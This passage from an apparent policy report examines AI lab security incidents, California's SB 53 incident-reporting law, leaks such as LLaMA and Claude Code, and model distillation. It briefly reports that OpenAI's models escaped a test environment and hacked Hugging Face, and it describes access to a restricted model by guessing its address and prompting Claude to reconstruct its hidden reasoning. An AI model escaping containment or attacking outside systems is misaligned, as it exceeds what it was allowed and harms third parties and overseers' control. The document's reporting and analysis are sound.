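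According to Aschenbrenner, the company also said he had been unforthcoming when investigators asked who had received the document, and it disliked how he had discussed policy with outsiders. A lawyer asked about his loyalty to the company and what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter supporting Altman. He concedes that he was sometimes undiplomatic, but he says OpenAI told him explicitly that the warning he had received earlier over the security memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning".

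OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. More than a week after the interview, the newsletter writer thezvi still reminded readers in *OpenAI #8* that they had heard only one side. In July, Bourgeois told the Times on OpenAI's behalf that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but "this did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

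Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree less than the headlines suggest. He admits sharing the document, and OpenAI admits that he raised concerns about security. They dispute whether the memo turned a reprimand into a dismissal. SecurityWeek's reporter inferred, largely from Aschenbrenner's own account, that the memo was the more likely cause. A copy of the warning or the dismissal letter might settle the matter, but the published accounts include neither.

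Both sides also had interests at stake. OpenAI had its reputation to protect. Aschenbrenner turned down equity worth close to a million dollars rather than sign the agreement that came with it, which suggests that speaking freely mattered to him. The interview also promoted his new essay series and investment firm, and Fortune (2025) later described how he turned the essays into an investment thesis for a hedge fund. None of this shows whether OpenAI's security was as bad as he said.

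### Loss, vulnerability and the next attacker

GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* reports that OpenAI's employees worried that if a private individual could break in, an adversary like China could too. That is a reasonable inference about the forum, since a capable intelligence service can presumably do what one hacker did. But people stretch it to cover the model weights, or treat it as evidence that China is trying to steal them. What the intruder took, what they could have taken and who might attack next are separate questions, and the breach is much better evidence on some than on others.

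The intrusion is evidence of loss, because someone took details about OpenAI's technology from the forum. The size of the loss is unknown, and nothing in the published accounts indicates that a competitor received the material.

The breach shows that outsiders could read the forum until OpenAI fixed the flaw, but it provides little evidence about whether they could have reached the model weights. The intruder may have tried to enter the model systems and failed, which would count in favour of OpenAI's defences, or may never have tried.

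In September 2026, outside researchers testing OpenAI's security used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to exploit a flaw in a forum. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reported that they combined this flaw with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on, which lets one login open several services, and reached internal systems in under 72 hours. They also got into an OpenAI repository on GitHub, where developers store code, according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026). The test is a reason to improve security, though it wasn't a theft by a rival. It also makes OpenAI's assurance that it fixed the 2023 flaw less reassuring, because fixing one flaw can leave others open.

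The 2023 breach is hardly evidence of who might attack next. If OpenAI was right about the intruder, it shows only that one individual was interested. The SweetSpecter emails are better evidence, since they suggest that a China-based group was trying to get into OpenAI in 2024, though the attempt failed. The Times also pointed to testimony by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, that Chinese hackers had used his company's systems to attack US government networks. Even without the 2023 breach, the emails and the testimony make a decent case that hackers in China had both the interest and the ability to attack an American lab.

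Aschenbrenner could therefore be right that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service, even if the 2023 intruder took nothing of value and had no connection with any government.

### Whether a lab would have to report it now

California's current law on serious incidents at frontier labs would not have required OpenAI to report the 2023 breach. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

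The definition of such an incident is narrow. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other categories cover catastrophic harm involving a model, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. None of these would cover an intruder reading a staff forum. Even if a thief copied all the weights of a leading model, the developer would have no duty under this provision to tell the state unless such harm followed.

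A report might not reach the public either, because the law exempts these reports from California's public records act. From 2027 the state will publish only an annual summary with anonymised information. A state agency would at least have had a chance to question the developer's account, which no agency had in 2023. Large developers must also publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but the law's list of required topics does not mention algorithmic secrets.

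An incident in July 2026 showed how high the reporting threshold is. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but California said this did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI had since asked the state to strengthen the law. OpenAI had originally opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

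Unlike in 2023, OpenAI made a public statement about the Hugging Face incident, on 21 July, but it had much less choice this time. Hugging Face had published a disclosure five days earlier, which is cited in a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress. When an intruder reads only a lab's own messages, no outside victim can disclose the breach first.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on incident reporting by frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Whether either law would cover the theft of design secrets depends on how it defines an incident.

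When companies have no duty to report a breach, the public depends on employees who are willing to speak up. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 weakened its whistleblower protections and narrowed who qualifies for them. An employee who sent the board a memo like Aschenbrenner's today could not assume that the law would protect them.

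## Leaks and thefts in which China was not the suspect

A loss like the OpenAI breach might prompt talk of an international race because it is serious, or because people suspect China of causing it. If seriousness were enough, a serious loss with no Chinese suspect should prompt such talk too. Six cases from 2023 to 2026 provide a rough test. Five involve technology companies, and the sixth involves a defence contractor whose stolen hacking tools went to Russia.

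### Model weights: one leak and no confirmed theft

The theft of a frontier model's weights would probably be the most serious loss, but as of early December 2026 nobody has publicly confirmed one. That is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a lab may have no duty to report such a theft and a thief has good reason to keep quiet. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that selling public access to a stolen model would rarely be profitable. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to compete with OpenAI on price. If a thief used the model privately instead, outsiders would see little sign of it.

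The nearest public case is the leak of Meta's language model LLaMA. In early 2023 Meta offered the model, including its weights, to researchers it approved case by case. The following month somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, CyberScoop reported, and copies spread through torrents, a form of file sharing in which users download pieces of a file from one another. Someone also asked Meta to add the torrent link to its GitHub page.

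Meta had no practical way to get the copies back. But it had already been sharing the model with outsiders, so it mainly lost control over who used it.

After the leak, people mainly argued about whether models should be published openly. Some worried that LLaMA would help produce spam, scams and propaganda. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, replied in *Runaway LLaMA* that openly published models had so far done much more good than harm. It also pointed out that bad actors would use the leaked weights while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright. A Stanford team, for example, had built a version of LLaMA that followed instructions better but was withholding the weights while it talked to Meta.

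National rivalry was not a major theme of the reaction to the LLaMA leak, even though a developer in Beijing could download the model as easily as one in California. If the worry is that rivals will catch up, it should hardly matter whether they steal the weights or find them on a message board.

### Anthropic's lapses in 2026

On 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the full source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a public website where Anthropic had accidentally published it. Developers who distribute software through a registry called npm normally upload only the finished version that computers run. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that one Claude Code release also contained a source map, a file that links the finished program to its original code. Within hours people had copied the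 code to several places on GitHub.

Anthropic blamed human error and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or passwords. The week before, another lapse had let Fortune (2026) obtain a draft blog post describing an unreleased model larger and more capable than any Anthropic then sold.

The code contained no model weights, so nobody could use it to run Claude independently, but it did show competitors how Anthropic had turned a model into a successful product. VentureBeat put Claude Code's annualised revenue at $2.5 billion and called the leak a "literal blueprint" for rivals, from established giants to smaller companies such as Cursor. As with LLaMA, Chinese companies could study the leaked material too, but coverage focused on Anthropic's carelessness and its commercial competitors.

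A week later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The project gave more than 40 technology firms and other institutions access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly, so that they could use its hacking skills for defence. Members of a private group on the chat service Discord gained access the same day by guessing the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

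One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) adds that the guess relied on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier stolen from Mercor, which supplies training data.

These accounts all come from Bloomberg, which relied on a person familiar with the matter but also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that its own systems were affected.

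The group could use Mythos but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could stop them by cutting off access. Members had reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks, though not for hacking. A hostile group with the same access could have done much more damage. Tech Brew (2026) cited the incident as a reason to doubt that limited releases work, and security executive David Lindner told Fortune he was not surprised that the model had got out so quickly. Both were concerned about whether Anthropic could control access at all, not about which country might benefit.

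### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Elon Musk's xAI refers prominently to an AI race in two lawsuits, but the race is between American companies. xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li was among the company's first 20 or so engineers and helped to train its model, Grok. He sold about $7 million of company shares in two sales in June and July 2025. On 25 July, the day the second payment arrived, he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

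xAI said it discovered the copying on 11 August during a routine check of security logs, and that Li admitted it in a handwritten statement with his lawyer present. It accused him of taking its "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). In September Judge Rita Lin ordered Li to hand over his devices and temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor. Li has denied wrongdoing. The complaint relies heavily on his alleged confession, so the suit may turn on what exactly he wrote.

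xAI claims in its complaint that the files could save OpenAI and other competitors billions of dollars and years of work, and give them an edge in "the race to dominate the AI landscape". As the plaintiff, xAI had an obvious interest in making these estimates large. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) repeated the phrase about the race in its account of the stakes.

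In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring at least eight xAI employees as part of a scheme to obtain source code and knowledge of how to build data centres quickly. xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted an unlawful advantage in "the race to build the best artificial intelligence models", according to Courthouse News' *Elon Musk's xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets*.

OpenAI (2025) replied in court that it had not asked Li to download anything, that he had sent it no code and that he had never joined the company. It called the suit part of Musk's "ongoing harassment". Judge Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. xAI's revised complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, and Lin dismissed that complaint for good in June. Lin held that asking candidates about past work is routine and does not amount to encouraging them to steal, according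 to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

That ruling cleared OpenAI but did not decide whether Li took the files. xAI's separate suit against him was still open in June, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Li's case is a useful comparison because he is a Chinese national but the alleged beneficiary was American. xAI mentions his passport when it identifies the parties. Its argument about harm focuses on OpenAI, although one paragraph adds that "foreign entities" could also use the files. At least one outlet gave his nationality more prominence. NTD's headline, *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft* (2025), put it before OpenAI's name. If OpenAI's account is correct, the headline was also wrong that he had joined the company.

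### Files opened in Iran and tools sold to Russia

In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers on charges of stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. Samaneh Ghandali and her sister Soroor had both worked at Google, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, worked at another company. The Google secrets concerned Tensor, the processor in its Pixel phones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026). Tensor is a different chip from the Tensor Processing Unit in Linwei Ding's files.

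Prosecutors say Samaneh Ghandali transferred about 300 files between August 2021 and July 2023. Google's security systems detected the activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, she then signed a statement saying she had shared nothing outside Google, while she and Khosravi began photographing hundreds of screens of confidential material. She allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work computer the night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, and the photographs were opened there on one of her devices.

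These are still allegations. Khosravi pleaded not guilty in March, according to Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets*. When the Justice Department announced the charges, it did not put a value on the files or identify anyone in Iran who had received them. It charged the three with theft, conspiracy and obstruction but not economic espionage, so prosecutors do not have to prove intent to help the Iranian government.

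Officials' statements went beyond the charges. US Attorney Craig Missakian promised to prosecute people who steal technology for improper gain or "to benefit countries that wish us ill". *US feds say trade secrets with security implications stolen, accessed from Iran* (Ritti, 2026) linked the indictment to Ding's conviction the month before and to rising tension in the Middle East. Discussion of the case focused on national security, and nobody seems to have said the United States was in a race with Iran.

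The sixth case has the strongest evidence and probably the most serious loss, though it does not involve AI. Peter Williams, an Australian, was a general manager at a US defence contractor that sold hacking tools only to the American government and selected allies. He pleaded guilty to stealing eight components of these tools over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. The tools exploited software flaws that had no fix. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) identifies the buyer as Operation Zero, which advertises to customers including the Russian government.

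Williams received $1.3 million in cryptocurrency and admitted that his employer lost $35 million. US Attorney Jeanine Pirro gives the price as "up to $4 million" in the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. That figure probably includes later payments promised in the contracts for technical support. Pirro said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices. But it is unclear which tools Williams sold, and his lawyers said they were not classified, according to ClearanceJobs (2026).

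Williams was sentenced to 87 months in prison in February 2026, and the United States imposed sanctions on the broker the same day. Officials spoke of betrayal, greed and danger to national security, but none of those the Justice Department quoted mentioned a race.

### Severity and race language compared

The table ranks the six cases roughly by what someone who obtained the material could do with it and how strong the evidence of a loss is. The order in the middle is debatable. For instance, xAI's loss would rank higher if a competitor had received its entire code base.

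| Case | Severity of the loss | Who gained, or might have | Race language in the main reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, 2022–2025 | High: eight hacking tools, $35 million loss, guilty plea | A Russian broker and its customers | None; officials spoke of national security |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Fairly high: complete weights, impossible to recall, though Meta was already sharing them | Anyone with an internet connection | Little or none; people argued about openness and misuse |
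| Claude Code, 2026 | Medium: full source code of a major product, but no weights | Any competitor | Little or none; coverage stressed carelessness and commercial rivals |
| xAI, 2025 | Uncertain: possibly the whole code base, but no evidence that a rival received it | OpenAI, according to xAI | Strong, but about a race between companies |
| Google phone chips, 2021–2023 | Uncertain: hundreds of files, with the charges unproven | Unknown | None; officials spoke of national security |
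| Mythos, 2026 | Low so far: use of a restricted model, but no weights | A private Discord group | Little or none; critics doubted limited releases |

None of the six cases led to much talk of a race between countries. The losses ranged from two weeks' use of a chatbot to tools for breaking into millions of devices, so a serious loss does not seem to be enough to prompt such talk.

The xAI suits suggest that people may talk of a race whenever the party that gains is a close competitor in AI, and not only when the suspect is Chinese. OpenAI is a close competitor of xAI, and China is one of the United States, whereas few people think that Russia or Iran is about to overtake American AI. Both explanations fit thefts that benefit China, so only a case involving another strong AI power, such as a theft for a leading French company, could distinguish between them. The leaks of LLaMA and Claude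 Code also suggest that a possible benefit to China is not enough to prompt talk of a race when nobody has accused a Chinese organisation of taking anything.

Six hand-picked cases can support only weak conclusions. All were chosen because they had no Chinese suspect, so they cannot show how people react when there is one. The clearest severe loss had nothing to do with AI, so it is not surprising that it led to no talk of an AI race. A different selection would add other reactions. For instance, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) called for better rules on sharing information.

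The type of source also affects the wording. Plaintiffs have reason to exaggerate the stakes, and law enforcement agencies tend to reuse stock phrases. The FBI's San Francisco division promised to protect valuable American technology after the Iranian arrests, and it made a very similar promise in the Justice Department's announcement of Ding's conviction. A better test would count mentions of an AI race in the same newspapers and official statements for every incident above a certain size over several years, with and without Chinese suspects.

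## Distillation: how it works and whether it is theft

In most of the cases so far, someone obtained files or access that the owner had not meant to give them. Distillation uses only the answers that labs sell to their customers, so people who call it theft have to say what the copier has taken, and that depends on how the technique works.

### From prompts to a trained model

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described "knowledge distillation", in which a "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then picking one. In the original technique, the student learns to match all of those probabilities. If the teacher is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" 90 per cent and "Sydney" 6 per cent, the student learns that Canberra is the right answer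 and that Sydney is the most likely wrong one.

Customers of a commercial model do not see enough of those probabilities to do this, as the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A competitor has to train on the finished text instead, which most people now also call distillation.

Distillation starts with choosing prompts. A rival of Larkfield, the hypothetical lab with a prized method for teaching models to program, would need many varied problems of the right difficulty to teach its own model to fix bugs. Lambert writes in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that getting good prompts is now often the hardest part.

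The rival then sends the problems to Larkfield's model and saves the replies. It would also like to have the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, because a worked solution teaches a student much more than the result alone, but labs usually hide this reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek got around this by showing Claude a completed response and asking it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to it.

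The next step is filtering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's first well-known reasoning model, describes how the company's researchers filtered data generated by their own models. They collected several responses to each prompt, kept only the correct ones, and discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. Larkfield's rival could do much the same by running each piece of code and discarding whatever failed.

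Finally, the rival fine-tunes its model, which means training it further on a relatively small set of chosen examples. For each token in one of Larkfield's answers, training adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability the student assigns to that token. In symbols, training minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t in the answer and p is the probability the student assigns to it.

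The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. A simple program can grade most mathematics and code, but essays and advice require judgment, so a developer may use a stronger model to score each attempt against a list of criteria. The weaker model then learns from its own answers, and only the scores come from the stronger model. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude for this kind of grading. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that DeepSeek was probably experimenting, and that a live training run was very unlikely because the access was spread over so many accounts.

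Distillation transfers behaviour, such as facts, style and ways of breaking a problem into steps. It can also transfer quirks. In a later post, Lambert gives distillation as the reason some Chinese models say they are Claude. The teacher's weights do not pass to the student, which often has a different size and design. The teacher's answers also don't reveal its training data, training code or algorithmic secrets. Larkfield's rival would have many examples of good bug fixes, but it would not know how Larkfield trained a model to produce them.

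### The scale of the alleged campaigns

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic alleged can seem either trivial or enormous, depending on whether they are compared with the data used to pretrain a model or the data used to fine-tune it. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, or perhaps 1,500 English words, the total would be roughly 32 billion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns language and general knowledge from a huge mass of text. For R1, which DeepSeek built on V3's base model, *DeepSeek-R1* lists 804,745 fine-tuning examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all.

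| Company | Alleged exchanges | Tokens, at 2,000 each | Relative to V3's pretraining data | Relative to R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% | 7% |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.05% | 1.6 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.18% | 6 times |
| All three | 16.55 million | 33.1 billion | 0.22% | 7.7 times |

All three companies' exchanges together would amount to about one part in 450 of V3's pretraining data, but nearly eight times R1's fine-tuning data. The results differ so much because pretraining needs trillions of tokens of ordinary text, while a few billion well-chosen tokens can be enough for fine-tuning, which teaches a model how to use what it has learned. Distilled answers are mostly used in fine-tuning, so the comparison with R1's data is more relevant.

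Anthropic's announcement does not give the length of the exchanges, and the assumed length matters a great deal for DeepSeek. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for long programming sessions. At 25,000, the three companies' total would still be below 3 per cent of V3's pretraining data, but DeepSeek's share would rise to 3.75 billion tokens, almost as much as R1's entire fine-tuning set.

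The calculation only illustrates scale. It does not show whether any of Claude's answers went into V3 or R1, how many exchanges remained after filtering, or what any model learned from them.

### How much it helps

DeepSeek provided some of the best public evidence that distillation can work better for small models than direct reinforcement learning. It distilled R1 into smaller models by fine-tuning versions of Alibaba's open model, Qwen, and Meta's Llama on roughly 800,000 examples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, reports that the resulting models did better than small models DeepSeek had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning.

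Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the Qwen students with R1 on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
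| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scores close to its teacher, R1. This is more impressive than it looks in the table, because R1 has 671 billion weights in total and uses only some of them for each token. The smallest student still does well on MATH, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A developer that reported only MATH scores could make its student look much better than it is.

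Epoch AI used such results to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. The savings were more than a hundredfold on MATH but only severalfold on GPQA. For models that must be good at many things, it looked at Olmo 3, an open American model whose training included distillation. Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, though other improvements contributed to that. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the computing power needed across a broad range of tasks severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so on this estimate distillation would narrow the gap without closing it. The White House seems to agree in part. Its April 2026 memo, as quoted in Daily AI Bites' *Model Distillation Wars* (2026), says that models distilled without permission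 do not match the full performance of the original.

Practitioners mostly agree that distillation is a good way to start. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the alleged volume of distillation by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but DeepSeek's would have a negligible effect. Distillation helps most when a developer enters an area where it has little data. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent Chinese labs distill because they are short of good data, while labs inside large technology companies can draw on data from the rest of the business.

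After that start, most of the improvement has to come from the model's own attempts in reinforcement learning. A competitor can't get this improvement by buying tokens from Anthropic. The competitor needs chips, automatically checkable tasks and engineers who can stop the model from cheating on them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at the AI company Zyphra, therefore argues that Chinese progress would not slow much if American labs cut off access to their models.

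The writer's main example is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no fine-tuning on worked solutions first. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. R1, which was also fine-tuned on examples, scored only about two points higher, although its answers were easier to read. This is good evidence that a developer can produce strong reasoning without a teacher model. The evidence is imperfect, though, because *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model's web data included many answers written by OpenAI models.

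Researchers have often found that distilling from a particular teacher model makes the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. According to Lambert's later post, teams that publish their full training recipes have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and a smaller, unexpected model often works better. If that holds more widely, keeping the newest American model away from Chinese labs would set them back less than its test scores suggest.

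Anthropic disagrees, saying that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. No public experiment has tested this. The obvious test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results across many tasks. Bahrad Sokhansanj, in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), notes that DeepSeek had far fewer alleged exchanges than the other two companies but makes some of China's strongest models. This is weak evidence against Anthropic's claim, because DeepSeek could have used other American models or got more out of each exchange.

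 A severalfold saving is worth a great deal to a company that is short of chips, even if it could eventually manage without.

### What the law calls it

No court seems to have decided whether distilling a competitor's model is illegal. The trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler told The New York Times in June 2026 that the answer isn't clear, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Lee (2026) writes in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how the copier got access to the teacher model and what limits a contract or statute put on that access.

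**Terms of service.** Breach of contract is the easiest claim to prove. AI companies have long barred customers from using outputs to build competing models, so a company that accepts those terms and then trains a rival model on the outputs is in breach. Anthropic also does not sell Claude in China. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls contract law "the real battleground".

But Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* points out that a contract generally binds only its parties. A lab that bought Claude's answers from a reseller may never have agreed to anything with Anthropic. Federal copyright law can also override some contract terms. Even a clear breach of contract isn't theft, just as a tenant who sublets a flat against the lease hasn't stolen it.

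**Fraud in opening accounts.** Anthropic alleges that the companies used fraudulent accounts and replaced those it banned with new ones. This is probably the best basis for a criminal case. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits entering a computer system without authorisation. In United States v. Cuomo, an appeals court upheld the convictions under the Act of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a state website to extract protected records. Prosecutors could argue that a company that returns under a false name after a ban has also entered without authorisation.

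The defence would rely on Van Buren v. United States. In that 2021 case, the Supreme Court held that the Act restricts which parts of a system people may enter, not why they use information they are allowed to see. A paying customer who misuses answers therefore probably does not violate the Act. Sokhansanj considers the Act more promising than trade-secret law, but thinks that breaking the terms of service would not usually be enough on its own. Prosecutors would have to rely on the false identities and evaded bans, and prove who was behind them.

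The argument for a trade-secret claim is that everything the model has learned is a valuable secret that cost billions of dollars to produce. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* quotes an analysis that says the owner offers this secret only through controlled access. Although no single answer reveals the secret, millions of answers might reveal a lot of it. There is some precedent for protecting a whole whose parts are public. In Compulife Software v. Newman, an appeals court let a claim proceed over the mass collection of life insurance quotes, even though anyone could look up each quote online.

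Secrecy is hard to show because labs give these answers to anyone with an account. US law also generally allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. European law does too unless a contract forbids it, according to *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*. Sokhansanj adds that Compulife involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code, and concludes that a claim based on the labs' own descriptions of distillation would very probably fail. If so, a charge of economic espionage would fail too, since it also requires a trade secret.

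Sokhansanj says the case would be different if distillers had obtained full non-public reasoning, but saw no evidence in July 2026 that they had. In October, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers had found a flaw in an OpenAI process that let them move reasoning traces between models. A company that exploited such a flaw would be taking reasoning the lab had kept private.

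The June 2026 ruling that cleared OpenAI in xAI's suit offers only limited guidance on distillation, because it depended largely on whether OpenAI had induced an engineer to take secrets. In a distillation case, the plaintiff would accuse the competitor of collecting the material directly, so whether the material was secret would matter much more.

**Copyright.** A lab could argue that a competitor copied millions of passages of text to build a substitute for its product. The closest ruling that supports this argument is from the Third Circuit appeals court, which ruled against a start-up in a dispute over content from Westlaw, a legal research service. But the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

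Copyright requires a human author, which is a serious problem for the labs. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't involve enough human contribution for the output to be protected (Fenwick, *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*). Even if they did, the distiller wrote the prompts, so the lab would not be the obvious author. *From Prompt to Clone* (Philipp, 2026) also finds that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing law.

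"Theft" is therefore a poor description of what is publicly alleged. The word usually implies that someone took the lab's property, and labs have little or no legal property right in their models' ordinary answers. Anthropic's announcement doesn't use the word, and instead describes "illicit" extraction and fraudulent accounts. Breach of contract and deception are still wrongs, and they can cause a company real losses.

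### The charge of double standards

Labs routinely distil their own models, and nobody objects. Google's technical report on Gemma 3 describes distillation from a larger model, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model and used an internal version of R1 to generate training data for V3's finished chat model. The technique is the same as in the alleged campaigns, so any wrong must lie in the lack of permission or in how the copier got access.

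American companies have also distilled one another's models without obvious permission. On 30 April 2026, during the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under questioning that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). LatestLY's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Used OpenAI Models for Grok Training* quotes him as saying "partly", after first calling distillation a general practice among AI companies. His admission about xAI is strong evidence because it was against his interest, but his claim about other companies is weaker evidence because it made xAI's conduct look normal.

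Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the Chinese case that Americans apply a double standard. It notes that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built the models Alpaca and Vicuna from the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models, and argues that Americans call this theft only when Chinese companies do it. Lambert, who has no reason to take China's side, similarly says that academics and small developers used to worry about the terms of service, but no company took action against them.

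Another of Fudan's examples is less convincing. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor built its model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first did not say so. But Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to use, so what the company did is different from collecting answers through false accounts.

The alleged Chinese campaigns differ from the American examples in some ways. Anthropic describes thousands of fake accounts and evasion of a ban on sales to China, while Musk, in his reported testimony, did not say how xAI obtained OpenAI's outputs. An American official may also reasonably worry more about a Chinese competitor than about xAI, but that is a national security concern and would apply equally if the Chinese company had obtained the answers with permission.

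The labs' complaints about distillation are awkward because they trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking. Authors accused Anthropic of downloading about seven million pirated books. In June 2025 a California court held that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, a US rule that permits some copying without consent, but let the claims about pirated copies go ahead. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Lichtenberg (2026) recalled the settlement in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, when the company made its accusation. Musk asked online how anyone dared to steal what Anthropic had stolen from human coders. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have since sued the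 companies behind his own model, Grok, over allegedly pirated books.

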